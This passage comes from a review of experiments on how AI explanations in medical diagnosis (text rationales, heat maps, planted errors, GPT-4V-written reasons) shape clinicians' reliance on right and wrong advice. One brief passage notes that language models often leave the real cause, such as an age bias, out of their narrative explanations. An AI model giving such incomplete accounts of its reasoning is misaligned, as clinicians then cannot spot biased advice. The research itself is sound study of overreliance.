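Explanations should therefore help when their quality matches that of the advice, as in the revealing and convincing cases, and do harm when it does not. Saliency maps had roughly this effect. With text, participants responded less to explanation quality and agreed with the AI more often overall, 67.3 per cent of the time compared with an average of 63.8 per cent for the other versions.

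When the AI was wrong, that tendency made participants 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text than with a saliency map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. When wrong advice came with a good text explanation, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with it than with no explanation. The same tendency helped when the AI was right but its explanation was poor. Participants then did 6.6 points better with text than with a map, because they accepted the advice anyway.

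Over all cases, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and the four versions did not differ significantly in accuracy. The balance depends on how often the AI is right. If text lowers accuracy by 6.2 points relative to the maps on the 30 per cent of cases with wrong advice, but matches them overall, it must raise accuracy by about 2.7 points on the other 70 per cent. With the same two effects, text would be 1.8 points ahead of the maps if the AI were right 90 per cent of the time, and 1.8 points behind if it were right half the time. A study that reports only average accuracy could therefore find that text helps, harms or makes no difference, depending on how often its AI is right.

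### Adding a heat map to the text

Combining text with a heat map worked best when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice. In the researchers' statistical model, accuracy in those cases was about 84 per cent with both, 79 per cent with a map alone, 77 per cent with no explanation and 76.5 per cent with text alone. When they did not match, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with a map alone and by 3.9 points with both, though the second fall was not quite significant (P = 0.06).

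Kayser and colleagues suggest that participants combined the written and visual clues. If the text mentions the base of the left lung but the map highlights the right shoulder, something is wrong, and a reader with only the text would not know. The map is also harder than the text to mistake for good evidence. When participants correctly rejected the AI's advice, they rated saliency maps as more useful if the radiologists had rated those maps worse, presumably because a map highlighting the wrong area had helped them spot the error. Their ratings of the text showed no such pattern.

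Extra time does not seem to explain the benefit. Participants spent 36.0 seconds on a case with no explanation, 42.8 with text, and 43.1 with text and a heat map, so adding the map took almost no extra time. They also spent no longer on poor explanations than on good ones, which suggests that poor explanations did not lead them to look harder.

These results depend on a small number of images. If the AI was right for 70 per cent of them, only about 24 came with wrong advice, and most explanations of wrong advice were poor. The 10.1-point effect of good explanations of wrong advice therefore probably comes from a dozen images or fewer. When the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, some effects were no longer significant, but the advantage of the combination in matching cases remained significant. Every version included the AI's prediction, so the experiment does not show whether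 participants would have done better without advice.

### The version clinicians preferred

At the end, participants ranked the four versions.

| | Average rank | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 38.9% |
| Text and saliency map | 2.05 | 40.0% |
| Prediction alone | 2.98 | 14.4% |
| Saliency map | 3.11 | 6.7% |

The radiologists whom Spitzer and colleagues tested had rated three formats of advice about equally helpful, but these participants gave text the highest scores on all five qualities in the survey and rated it the most useful during the cases. They also judged the system with saliency maps to be 17 per cent less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same classifier. Jacovi and colleagues would call this difference in trust unwarranted, because it came only from the presentation.

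The vote for first place was nearly even between the combination and text alone, although text alone performed worst when the AI was wrong.

### Text written by a second model

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested text with a much looser connection to the diagnosis. Their own classifiers diagnosed photographs of skin. They then gave each photograph and its diagnosis to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, which wrote reasons for the diagnosis. GPT-4V had no information about how the classifier had reached the diagnosis, so its text could describe that process correctly only by coincidence.

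Xu and colleagues told GPT-4V to write short bullet points, list only criteria it was certain of, and add nothing else. They did not ask for doubts or for evidence against the diagnosis. When the classifier was wrong, GPT-4V therefore had instructions to argue for the wrong disease using only supporting evidence. They acknowledge that this prompt may have produced a confident tone.

The experiment compared the text with three alternatives: the prediction with the classifier's confidence in it, a Grad-CAM heat map, and a set of three similar photographs from the training data. The reader can compare the photographs with the patient's skin, which takes more effort than reading a sentence. But all three photographs had the predicted diagnosis, so the reader could not see whether the patient's skin looked just as much like another disease.

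*Nature Medicine* published the study under a new title on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI. The published abstract, in Stanford's *All Publications*, has the same numbers of lay people and physicians and the same main conclusions as the preprint, but it makes a weaker claim about the effect of showing AI advice first.

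In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each judged whether the marks in 12 photographs were melanomas or harmless moles. The AI was right about 10 of the 12. Its advice raised participants' average accuracy from 69.7 to 75.8 per cent, and the preprint reports the change for each format.

| Change in lay people's accuracy, percentage points | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
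|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Formats that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. Text had the best average result because the AI was right five times out of six. Compared with the bare prediction, text added 4.8 points to the gain from right advice and 6.5 points to the loss from wrong advice. If the AI had been right less than about 58 per cent of the time, people would have done better without the text. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, makes a similar point about AI advice in general in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. She says that wrong advice did more harm than right advice did good, and that people improved on average because the model was very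 good.

The difference between text and the bare prediction across all cases could be due to chance (P = 0.102). The evidence that text increased the harm from wrong advice is somewhat stronger (P = 0.035). When the AI was right, even text explanations that dermatologists had rated as low in quality improved accuracy by 11.7 points more than a heat map and 9.2 points more than similar photographs.

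One of the misleading texts concerned a dysplastic naevus, an unusual-looking but benign mole, which the classifier had called a melanoma. GPT-4V cited the mole's colour and border and wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Xu and colleagues say the texts rarely invented signs but often cited criteria that the photograph only partly met. A lay person who checked the claim about shape could have seen a slightly lopsided mole and taken it as confirmation, unless she knew how many harmless moles are lopsided too.

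### Did physicians resist wrong advice?

The second experiment tested 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years of experience. They entered up to three diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, without a medical history or the chance to examine the patient. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis (eczema), pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease, or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system that affects the skin.

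Without AI, the participants' first diagnosis was right only 11.5 per cent of the time, and one of their three diagnoses was right 16.1 per cent of the time. The AI was right in about 79 per cent of cases, and its advice raised the accuracy of the first diagnosis by 21.5 percentage points. A clinic could expect a smaller gain, because the researchers had picked photographs to bring the AI's accuracy to 79 per cent. In their own tests, the classifier averaged 48 per cent accuracy across the four diseases.

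Physicians gained most from the bare prediction, 25.8 points, and least from text, 17.7 points. Lay people showed the opposite pattern. Zewe also reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. But with about 38 physicians for each format, the 8.1-point difference is uncertain. The 95 per cent interval runs from 20.7 points in favour of the bare prediction to 4.4 points in favour of text. The experiment therefore provides only weak evidence that text helped physicians less than the bare prediction did, and no evidence that it helped them more.

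Xu and colleagues also conclude that the AI's mistakes did not harm the physicians. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by 0 to 2.1 points, depending on the format, and none of the changes was significant. They write in the published abstract that physicians "remained resilient, benefiting irrespective of the AI model's accuracy", but these figures don't support the claim that physicians benefited from wrong advice.

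The claim of resilience is also weak because the physicians had very little accuracy to lose. Each saw two or three cases with wrong advice. With an unaided accuracy of 11.5 per cent, each physician would have got about 0.3 of these cases right on average without the AI, and probably fewer if the cases that fooled the AI were also hard for people. Even if every physician had copied every wrong diagnosis, accuracy on these cases would have fallen by at most about 11 points. Lay people started at about 70 per cent, so their accuracy could fall much further.

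On such a hard task, the AI is also most likely to mislead a physician by moving her from one wrong diagnosis to another, and accuracy would not show this. Suppose a photograph shows Lyme disease, a physician thinks it is ringworm, and the AI says it is pityriasis rosea. If she changes her answer to pityriasis rosea, she has followed wrong advice, but her accuracy stays the same because both answers are wrong. When a lay person chooses between melanoma and mole, switching to the AI's wrong answer always means giving up the correct one, so accuracy falls. Testing whether physicians resisted wrong advice would require counting how often their final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one. Other researchers could make this count, since Xu and colleagues have offered to share their data.

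With AI advice, about 33 per cent of the physicians' first diagnoses were correct. Even if all of these came from cases where the AI was right, the physicians put its correct diagnosis first in at most 42 per cent of such cases, though it may have been among their three answers in up to 75 per cent. People who pass over more than half of the correct advice will also pass over much of the wrong advice, even if they cannot tell the two apart. On these photographs, a physician who copied the AI would have been right more than twice as often as these physicians were.

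### Physicians and medical students

The 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians provide better evidence that expertise protects people. They relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong, and Xu and colleagues report that text misled them more easily. Xu told Columbia DBMI that an expert can compare an explanation with what she already knows, while someone with less experience may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

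That is a sensible account of expertise, and specialists may well use explanations this way, but it fits these physicians less well. Xu also told Zewe that clinicians catch bad explanations because they already have a diagnosis in mind, but in this experiment the physicians' own diagnosis was wrong nearly nine times out of ten.

The researchers' definition of deference makes the comparison harder to interpret. They called a participant deferential if all her correct answers came from cases where the AI was right. Deferential participants were 6.7 points more common among students than among physicians (95 per cent interval 0.4 to 13.0). But a person can meet this definition through ignorance. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 11.5 per cent of the time would have about a 74 per cent chance of missing all two or three cases where the AI was wrong, and would usually count as deferential.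 Students may have met the definition more often simply because they knew less dermatology.

The same difficulty affects the finding that deferential participants had been less accurate before they saw any advice (among lay people, 65.8 per cent compared with 72.5 per cent). Part of this gap comes from the definition, because a participant needed at least one correct answer without the AI's help to avoid the label. The people who most need help may still be the easiest to mislead, as the researchers suggest, but a fairer test would sort people by how often they changed their answers to match the AI's.

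Text did have one clear advantage for physicians, which was a stronger correlation between their confidence and their accuracy (0.494, compared with 0.084 without AI; P = 0.018). The benefit remained when the AI was wrong, while the other formats weakened the correlation. Xu and colleagues think that physicians were wary of the text and therefore thought harder about the case. The correlation seems to compare physicians with one another. If so, the more accurate physicians tended to be more confident, which would help a colleague decide whom to believe, but the correlation does not show whether a physician was more confident about her right diagnoses than about her wrong ones. Text and heat maps also raised physicians' average confidence slightly, by 3.5 and 2.8 points, whereas the bare prediction, which gave the largest gain in accuracy, did not raise it significantly.

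### Advice before or after the first diagnosis

Xu and colleagues also varied when the advice appeared. One group in each experiment made a diagnosis alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. The other group saw the advice with the photograph from the start, then reconsidered after the advice had disappeared.

Showing the advice first made almost no difference to final accuracy, which differed by 0.5 points among lay people and 2.0 among physicians, and neither difference was significant. The share of deferential participants was higher when the advice came first, by an average of 8.4 points among lay people, but this was not significant either. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19.0 points, for those who saw text. Xu told Columbia DBMI that text presented first produced particularly strong deference even in physicians.

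The researchers divided the physicians among eight combinations of format and order, with about 19 people in each, so 19 percentage points amounts to three or four people. The measure also doesn't distinguish deference from lack of knowledge. The preprint's abstract nevertheless says that showing AI suggestions first led to worse outcomes for both groups when the AI was wrong. The published abstract fits the results better, saying only that showing them first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", meaning a tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

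The researchers recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. This takes little effort, and it would let a hospital count how often the advice changed a diagnosis for better or worse. Their experiment doesn't show that committing first would make diagnoses more accurate.

### Explanations in a dermatologist's terms

Chanda and colleagues (2024), a research group in Germany, built and tested a system for dermatologists in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. The system distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles and explains its diagnosis in terms dermatologists use. Its explanations closely matched those that dermatologists gave, which makes them plausible and perhaps correct but doesn't test whether they are faithful to the model.

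Compared with a conventional AI system, the explanations significantly increased dermatologists' confidence in their own diagnoses and their trust in the system. Xu and colleagues cite the study as agreeing with their own finding that the format of an explanation made no significant difference to final diagnoses, so trust and confidence rose without a clear improvement in the dermatologists' decisions. If they got the same number of diagnoses right, they also became more confident in their mistakes, unless the extra confidence was limited to correct diagnoses.

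In a 2025 eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the group did find an improvement. The 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9 per cent with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7 per cent with explanations added (P = 0.013). Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas that a doctor recognises and the share of harmless moles that she recognises as harmless.

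The p-value implies that the true gain is probably between 0.6 and 5.0 points. An experiment of ordinary size could easily miss a gain that small, so the two studies need not contradict each other. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. If explanations had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 34 to 20 would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time. If the phase with explanations always followed the phase without them, practice could account for part of the improvement.

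Balanced accuracy could improve because people reject more of the AI's mistakes or because they accept more of its correct diagnoses. In Xu's experiment with lay people, text explanations raised average accuracy by 7.7 points but made the AI's mistakes more harmful, so an improvement of 2.8 points could have either cause.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement disappears when each outcome is considered separately. Participants in Kayser's experiment liked text best, and specialised explanations raised trust and confidence in Chanda's. Overall accuracy changed little with the format in either experiment, and in Kayser's the harm appeared only when the researchers analysed wrong advice separately.

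Expertise probably matters, but it cannot explain the whole difference between the two studies. Both groups had medical training, and Kayser's participants could read chest X-rays, yet text still led them to accept wrong advice more often. Wrong advice did not measurably reduce the accuracy of Xu's physicians. The form of the question may account for much of this contrast. Kayser's participants had to say whether a named finding was present, so agreeing with wrong advice always produced an error. Xu's physicians could name any of hundreds of diseases, and most of their answers were wrong to begin with.

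How much a clinician should rely on an AI also depends on the difficulty of the task. If a physician has almost no idea what a photograph shows, she can't check the explanation against her own view, and her best option is to follow an AI that is usually right. A clinician who can usually read the image has more to lose by giving up her own judgment, but she is also better able to check the explanation. Explanations seem most likely to help between these extremes, where clinicians know enough to spot a bad reason but still make mistakes that the AI could correct.

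The texts were very different. Kayser's generator was trained on radiologists' reports, which often hedge, and it worked from the classifier's representation of the image. GPT-4V worked from the photograph and a diagnosis it had to accept, and was told to mention only what it was certain of. If every diagnosis comes with a confident text, readers have few signs of which ones are wrong. Hedging could provide such signs if it became stronger when the AI was wrong, but Kayser and colleagues did not test the certainty of the wording separately from the rest of the text.

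The bare predictions also differed. Kayser's participants saw only the name of the finding, while Xu's also saw how confident the classifier was. A confidence figure can help people decide which advice to accept if it is usually lower for wrong diagnoses, which may be one reason physicians did so well without an explanation. None of these experiments gave the same clinicians a hedged text, a confident text and a plain confidence figure for the same diagnoses.

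## Experiments with deliberately wrong AI advice

Suppose two radiologists each read 20 scans with advice from an AI system that is right about 19 of them. One checks every suggestion against the scan, and the other copies them all. The copier gets 19 right, so the checker can beat her by one scan at most. If the AI were right about all 20, their scores could be identical, and nobody could use them to tell justified trust from deference.

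Some experiments include only cases where the AI's advice is correct. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* did this, and lists it as a limitation. An explanation that made clinicians accept all of the AI's advice would have done very well in such a test.

Instead of planting errors, researchers can include cases that a real system got wrong, as Spitzer and colleagues did with GPT-4's mistakes. But good systems make few mistakes, and often make them in hard cases. If a doctor also gets such a case wrong, the advice may have misled her, or she may have found the case hard. Planting errors avoids this problem, because researchers can show the same scan to some doctors with right advice and to others with wrong advice. If they assign the advice at random, any difference in accuracy beyond chance comes from the advice.

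Clinicians can be much less accurate when AI advice is wrong than when it is right. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which grades how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

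Planted errors can show whether an explanation makes people better at rejecting wrong suggestions. These figures do not predict how often a real product would mislead a radiologist, because the researchers invented the suggestions, and nearly a third of those after the first ten were wrong.

### Heat maps that pointed to the wrong evidence

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, which *JAMA* published in 2023. Their 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Each participant assessed two patients without AI, then six with it.

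For three of those six patients, the AI had a planted bias. According to a copy of the trial's registration on the website Syfrah, one version always rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over. Another did the same for heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and a third for COPD whenever a particular filter had been applied to the X-ray. Each participant saw only one of these biases.

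About half the participants saw only the AI's scores. The others also saw a Grad-CAM heat map whenever the AI scored a diagnosis above 50 out of 100. The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, reports how accuracy changed from the 73 per cent that clinicians achieved without AI.

| AI advice | Change in accuracy, percentage points | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no heat map | +2.9 | 75.9% |
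| Standard, with heat map | +4.4 | 77.4% |
| Biased, no heat map | −11.3 | 61.7% |
| Biased, with heat map | −9.1 | 63.9% |

Biased advice lowered accuracy far more than standard advice raised it. The loss was 2.2 points, or about a fifth, smaller with heat maps, but the difference was not significant. Accuracy with standard advice was also 1.5 points higher when heat maps were shown, so there is little sign that they helped with biased advice in particular.

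Most of the loss in accuracy was in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. The biased AI overdiagnosed, and the clinicians followed it. In each biased case, the AI was biased on only one of three diseases and gave standard predictions for the other two. If the published figures average over all three, accuracy for the disease with the planted bias must have fallen by more than 11.3 points.

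The researchers had expected the heat maps to reveal the bias, because the coloured areas lay on parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the disease. In the university's own account, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith give the example of patients over 80, for whom the maps highlighted low bone density. A clinician who understood the map could have worked out that the AI was responding to the patient's age.

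To do that, she has to notice that the colour is on the bones, remember that pneumonia does not show there, and conclude that the AI's score for this patient is worthless. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating, and hospital physicians may have had little practice with heat maps. The researchers also say that other kinds of clinician might have understood them better. The image filter was also hard to identify from a heat map, because a filter changes the whole X-ray and no single coloured area could show that it was the cause.

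Even a clinician who distrusted the map may not have known what to do next, since some patients over 80 do have pneumonia. She had to make her own diagnosis to replace the AI's score, and clinicians without AI got about a quarter of these diagnoses wrong.

### Quicker agreement with right and wrong advice

In 2022, a team from Johns Hopkins University and other American institutions gave 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists and most of them still in training, eight chest X-rays with advice from an imaginary AI. Six suggestions were right and two were wrong, and the researchers randomly varied which X-rays came with the wrong ones.

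Some physicians got "local" explanations, with boxes around the areas of the X-ray that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others got "global" explanations, with a typical X-ray of the suggested disease and a statement that the AI had found it similar to the patient's. Three radiologists made all the explanations by hand, so the explanations had no real model to describe, faithfully or unfaithfully.

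With right advice, physicians made the correct diagnosis 92.8 per cent of the time when they saw boxes and 85.3 per cent when they saw a typical X-ray. With wrong advice, the figures were 23.6 and 26.1 per cent. Only the first difference was significant, but each physician received just two wrong suggestions, which limited the experiment's power to detect a difference with wrong advice. Averaged over the experiment's mix of three right suggestions to one wrong, physicians were about 5 percentage points more accurate with boxes.

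Whether the advice was correct affected physicians' diagnoses much more than the kind of explanation did. One X-ray showed a dislocated joint at the collarbone. All 75 physicians who were given the correct diagnosis, with a box drawn on the image, diagnosed it correctly. When the advice wrongly suggested a thickened patch on the lining of the lung, also with a box, 3 of 23 physicians made the correct diagnosis. All of them had opened the X-ray before they saw any advice.

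Physicians also decided faster when advice came with boxes (about 19 seconds) than when it came with a typical X-ray (about 23 seconds). Wrong advice did not measurably slow them down.

The researchers combined agreement and speed into a measure of "simple trust", their term for reliance without verification. A physician scores high if she quickly adopts the AI's diagnosis and low if she quickly rejects it. Boxes raised this score whether the advice was right or wrong, which the researchers took as a sign that boxes might encourage overreliance.

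The measure may overstate the problem, because a box on the patient's own X-ray takes less time to read than a second X-ray for comparison. If both groups agree with wrong advice equally often, but physicians shown boxes take 19.6 seconds instead of 23.5, their score is about 20 per cent higher. Quick agreement can also mean that the physician had already reached the same diagnosis. When the advice was wrong, physicians were about equally accurate with either kind of explanation, so the evidence that boxes made them less critical is weak.

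The kind of explanation had no significant effect on how useful physicians rated the advice or how confident they said they were in their diagnosis. Radiologists rated right advice as much more useful than wrong advice, so they had some sense of which suggestions were bad. The difference was smaller among the other physicians.

### Errors in a language model's advice

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan ran a trial much closer to the use of narrative explanations. They posted the results in 2025 as a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half the physicians,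 the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

Physicians given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, which included the evidence they gave for and against each diagnosis. Those given flawed recommendations scored 73.3 per cent, a statistically adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95 per cent interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5 per cent of the time in the error-free group and 76.1 per cent in the flawed group, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

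Only half the recommendations in the second group contained errors. If the other half worked as well as in the first group, first-choice accuracy on the flawed cases was about 37 points lower. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

The preprint concludes that the flawed advice induced automation bias, which the study's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), had set out to measure. But the comparison does not isolate that bias, because both groups had AI advice. On the flawed cases, physicians in the second group made the right first choice roughly 54 per cent of the time. If they would have managed 80 per cent without AI, the errors lowered their accuracy by 26 points. If they would have managed only 54 per cent, the errors did no harm, and the whole gap between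 the groups is due to the good advice the other group received. Some harm is likely, but a third group with no AI would have shown how much. Jabbour's experiment had a no-AI baseline, so its 11-point loss is clearer evidence of harm.

The trial shows that trained physicians remained vulnerable, but the training may still have helped. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

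Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June. The trial again used six cases with errors in three, this time with 72 trained physicians and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red-to-green traffic light. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families.

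The second group scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging because the traffic light is meant to vary with the quality of the advice. The overall score does not show whether physicians rejected more of the errors or accepted more of the good advice. It also cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure.

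The traffic light may also be less reliable in a hospital. The researchers had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so there was no particular reason to expect the three rating models to make the same ones. When a language model makes its own mistake, other models trained on similar data may well make it too, and the light would then be green.

### Asking doctors to judge the advice

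A simpler remedy is to ask doctors, each time, whether they think the AI is right. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tried this with 20 physicians at a Japanese university hospital. The physicians read 20 medical histories that patients had given to an automated system, each with the system's list of ten possible diagnoses. They had three minutes per case to name up to three diagnoses. Half the physicians also had to say whether the correct diagnosis was on the list.

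The AI system produced the errors itself, but the researchers chose the cases so that exactly half its lists lacked the correct diagnosis. Physicians who had to judge the list were right in 41.5 per cent of cases, compared with 46 per cent for the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, since each group had only ten physicians. The 95 per cent interval for the effect of judging the list runs from about 13 points worse to 4 points better, which rules out the 15-point improvement the researchers had hoped for.

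The question helped so little because physicians usually said that the correct diagnosis was on the list, whether or not it was. They said so for 87 of the 100 lists that contained it and 64 of the 100 that did not. By the earlier formula for updating on a convincing account, a "yes" multiplied the odds that the list was right by 0.87/0.64, or about 1.4, which raises a 50 per cent chance to 58 per cent. A "no" was more informative and lowered the chance to 27 per cent, but physicians gave that answer only 49 times in 200.

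Sakamoto and colleagues also found that physicians who judged a list correctly diagnosed the patient correctly 54.5 per cent of the time, compared with 20.8 per cent for those who misjudged it. Knowing the diagnosis probably made many of the judgments correct, since a physician who recognises appendicitis can simply look for it on the list. The result therefore does not show that better judgment of the AI would produce better diagnoses.

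The physicians had no new evidence to help them answer the question. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest showing them the system's reasoning in advance as one way to prevent excessive confidence. That might help if the reasoning looked worse when the list was wrong, but the clinicians in Jabbour's study did not benefit much from heat maps that looked wrong.

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, an Oxford study by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, measured a similar skill without planted errors. Nine sonographers and a junior obstetric doctor estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with explanations that compared parts of the image with earlier scans. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate. It fell to 14.3 with explanations, but that further change was not significant.

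Nicolson and colleagues counted reliance as appropriate when participants followed the model where its estimate was better than their own, or disregarded it where it was worse. Reliance was appropriate 65.8 per cent of the time without explanations and 69.2 per cent with them, again not a significant change. Confidence rose slightly, but trust in the model did not. Participants responded very differently to the explanations. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49 to 98 per cent when explanations were added, while another's fell from 97 to 69. The study had only ten participants, too few to detect a modest benefit, and all of them went through the stages in the same order, so any benefit could not have been separated from the effect of practice.

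### Which results apply to narratives

Doctors follow wrong advice even when it comes without reasons, as clinicians in Jabbour's study did when they saw only the biased scores. So when a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis that comes with a narrative, the narrative may not be the cause, and experimenters have to test whether it makes acceptance more or less likely. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, confident language strengthens automation bias, but notes that the studies it covers did not test this directly.

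Jabbour's percentages should not be applied to text explanations, and it is hard to say whether the figures for text would be higher or lower. Clinicians would understand a sentence such as "I rated pneumonia as likely because the patient is over 80" much more easily than colour on the bones, and many would probably object to it. But a language model will often leave that sentence out, as the hint tests on commercial models showed. A clinician reading a narrative about cough, fever and a hazy lung would then see no evidence of the bias, whereas Jabbour's clinicians were at least shown it.

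The Johns Hopkins result on speed also applies only to the formats it tested. Boxes saved time compared with a second X-ray, but text takes longer to read than a prediction alone. Its more general finding that physicians did not slow down for wrong advice is more likely to hold for narratives, since poor explanations did not slow Kayser's participants down either.

Qazi's trials are the most directly relevant, because physicians read a language model's advice about written cases and could ignore it. They support the claim that a course in critical evaluation does not protect physicians enough. But neither trial varied whether physicians saw reasons, so neither shows how much the reasons influenced them. Written cases also leave out part of a doctor's work. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised evidence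 comes from fixed texts, whereas a doctor in a consultation is still collecting information when the advice arrives. She could ask the patient a question that exposes an error, or stop asking too soon.

Researchers can isolate the effect of an explanation by keeping the AI's advice the same and altering the explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this in ten cases, shuffling the explanation so that the weight the model had given to one input appeared beside another. The clinicians were not told. If clinicians respond to a shuffled explanation just as they do to the real one, its content is not what persuades them.

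The most informative trial of narratives would combine this idea with planted errors. Physicians would see right and wrong diagnoses for the same patients, with or without reasons, and another group would work without AI. A language model would have to write the reasons for the wrong diagnoses, as GPT-4V did for Xu's classifiers, because reasons written by researchers might be too easy to reject. The trial could then measure how much the reasons raised acceptance of right diagnoses and of wrong ones.

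## What clinicians say in interviews and surveys

Experiments can measure how often clinicians accept an AI's advice, but they rarely record why. To look for the reasons, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026, *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who worked in Australian intensive care.

The interviews took place between February and July 2024. None of the 14 interviewees had used AI-driven decision support, and three still worked with paper charts, so they were mostly predicting what they would want. Fewer clinicians are in that position now. In *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, Thompson (2026) reports that 89 per cent of 1,007 American clinicians had used AI for work in the past year, though only 20 per cent had any formal training in it.

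Rahman and colleagues showed participants a prototype that predicts up to eight hours ahead that a patient will trigger the hospital's early warning score, an alarm based on vital signs. Each alert listed the three factors behind the prediction in ranked order, rather than explaining it in a narrative.

### When they wanted reasons

The clinicians wanted explanations most for difficult decisions. One nurse saw less need for them when a system plans beds than when it diagnoses a pneumonia that could be mistaken for chronic lung disease. Two participants thought junior staff would need explanations more than senior staff. Seven wanted explanations to be short and optional, and five asked for clear graphics with very little text.

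That last request is hard for narrative explanations to meet. Clinicians in Kayser's X-ray experiment preferred text to heat maps, but they judged one image at a time with no patient waiting, and a nurse responding to several alarms may not want to read a paragraph.

Participants' trust depended on much besides the explanation. Twelve mentioned whether the system agreed with their own thinking, 11 mentioned seeing it perform well over time, and nine mentioned evidence that it worked, preferably in hospitals like theirs. Six said they would trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. Participants who did not raise a point did not necessarily disagree with it. One senior doctor would let the system decide which patients he should see first, but not which drug to give or how much.

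A good record and good test results in similar hospitals are sound reasons to trust an AI system. Agreement with the clinician's own view is a weaker reason. It is useful evidence if the system reached the same conclusion independently, but a clinician who trusts the system only when it agrees with her will never use it to correct her mistakes.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations become less important as clinicians gain experience with a system. This is plausible, but they interviewed each person only once, about a tool that none of them had used at work, so they could not have observed this change.

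### Two explanations of the same alert

The researchers also showed two cases in which the alert was right but two explanation methods disagreed. For one patient, the vital sign that later set off the alarm was first on one method's list and missing from the other's. For the other patient, both lists included the sign but ranked it differently.

The disagreement did not trouble the clinicians much, as long as the alert was accurate. Three of them pointed out that different evidence can lead to the same decision. Some looked harder at the case because of the differences, and nearly all said they would examine the patient and consider the wider circumstances anyway.

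That attitude is reasonable for an alert of this kind. The nurse goes to the bedside whether the system attributes the alert to the breathing rate or the blood pressure. A diagnosis is different because the treatment depends on it. If one explanation attributes a patient's breathlessness to a clot and another to fluid on the lungs, the doctor can't act on both.

When an alert appears, clinicians also cannot check whether it meets the condition of being accurate. Rahman and colleagues chose only correct predictions, and they suggest that future research look at predictions that conflict with clinicians' expectations. Their interviews therefore cannot show whether a clinician would notice a bad explanation of a false alarm, or whether disagreement between methods would help her notice.

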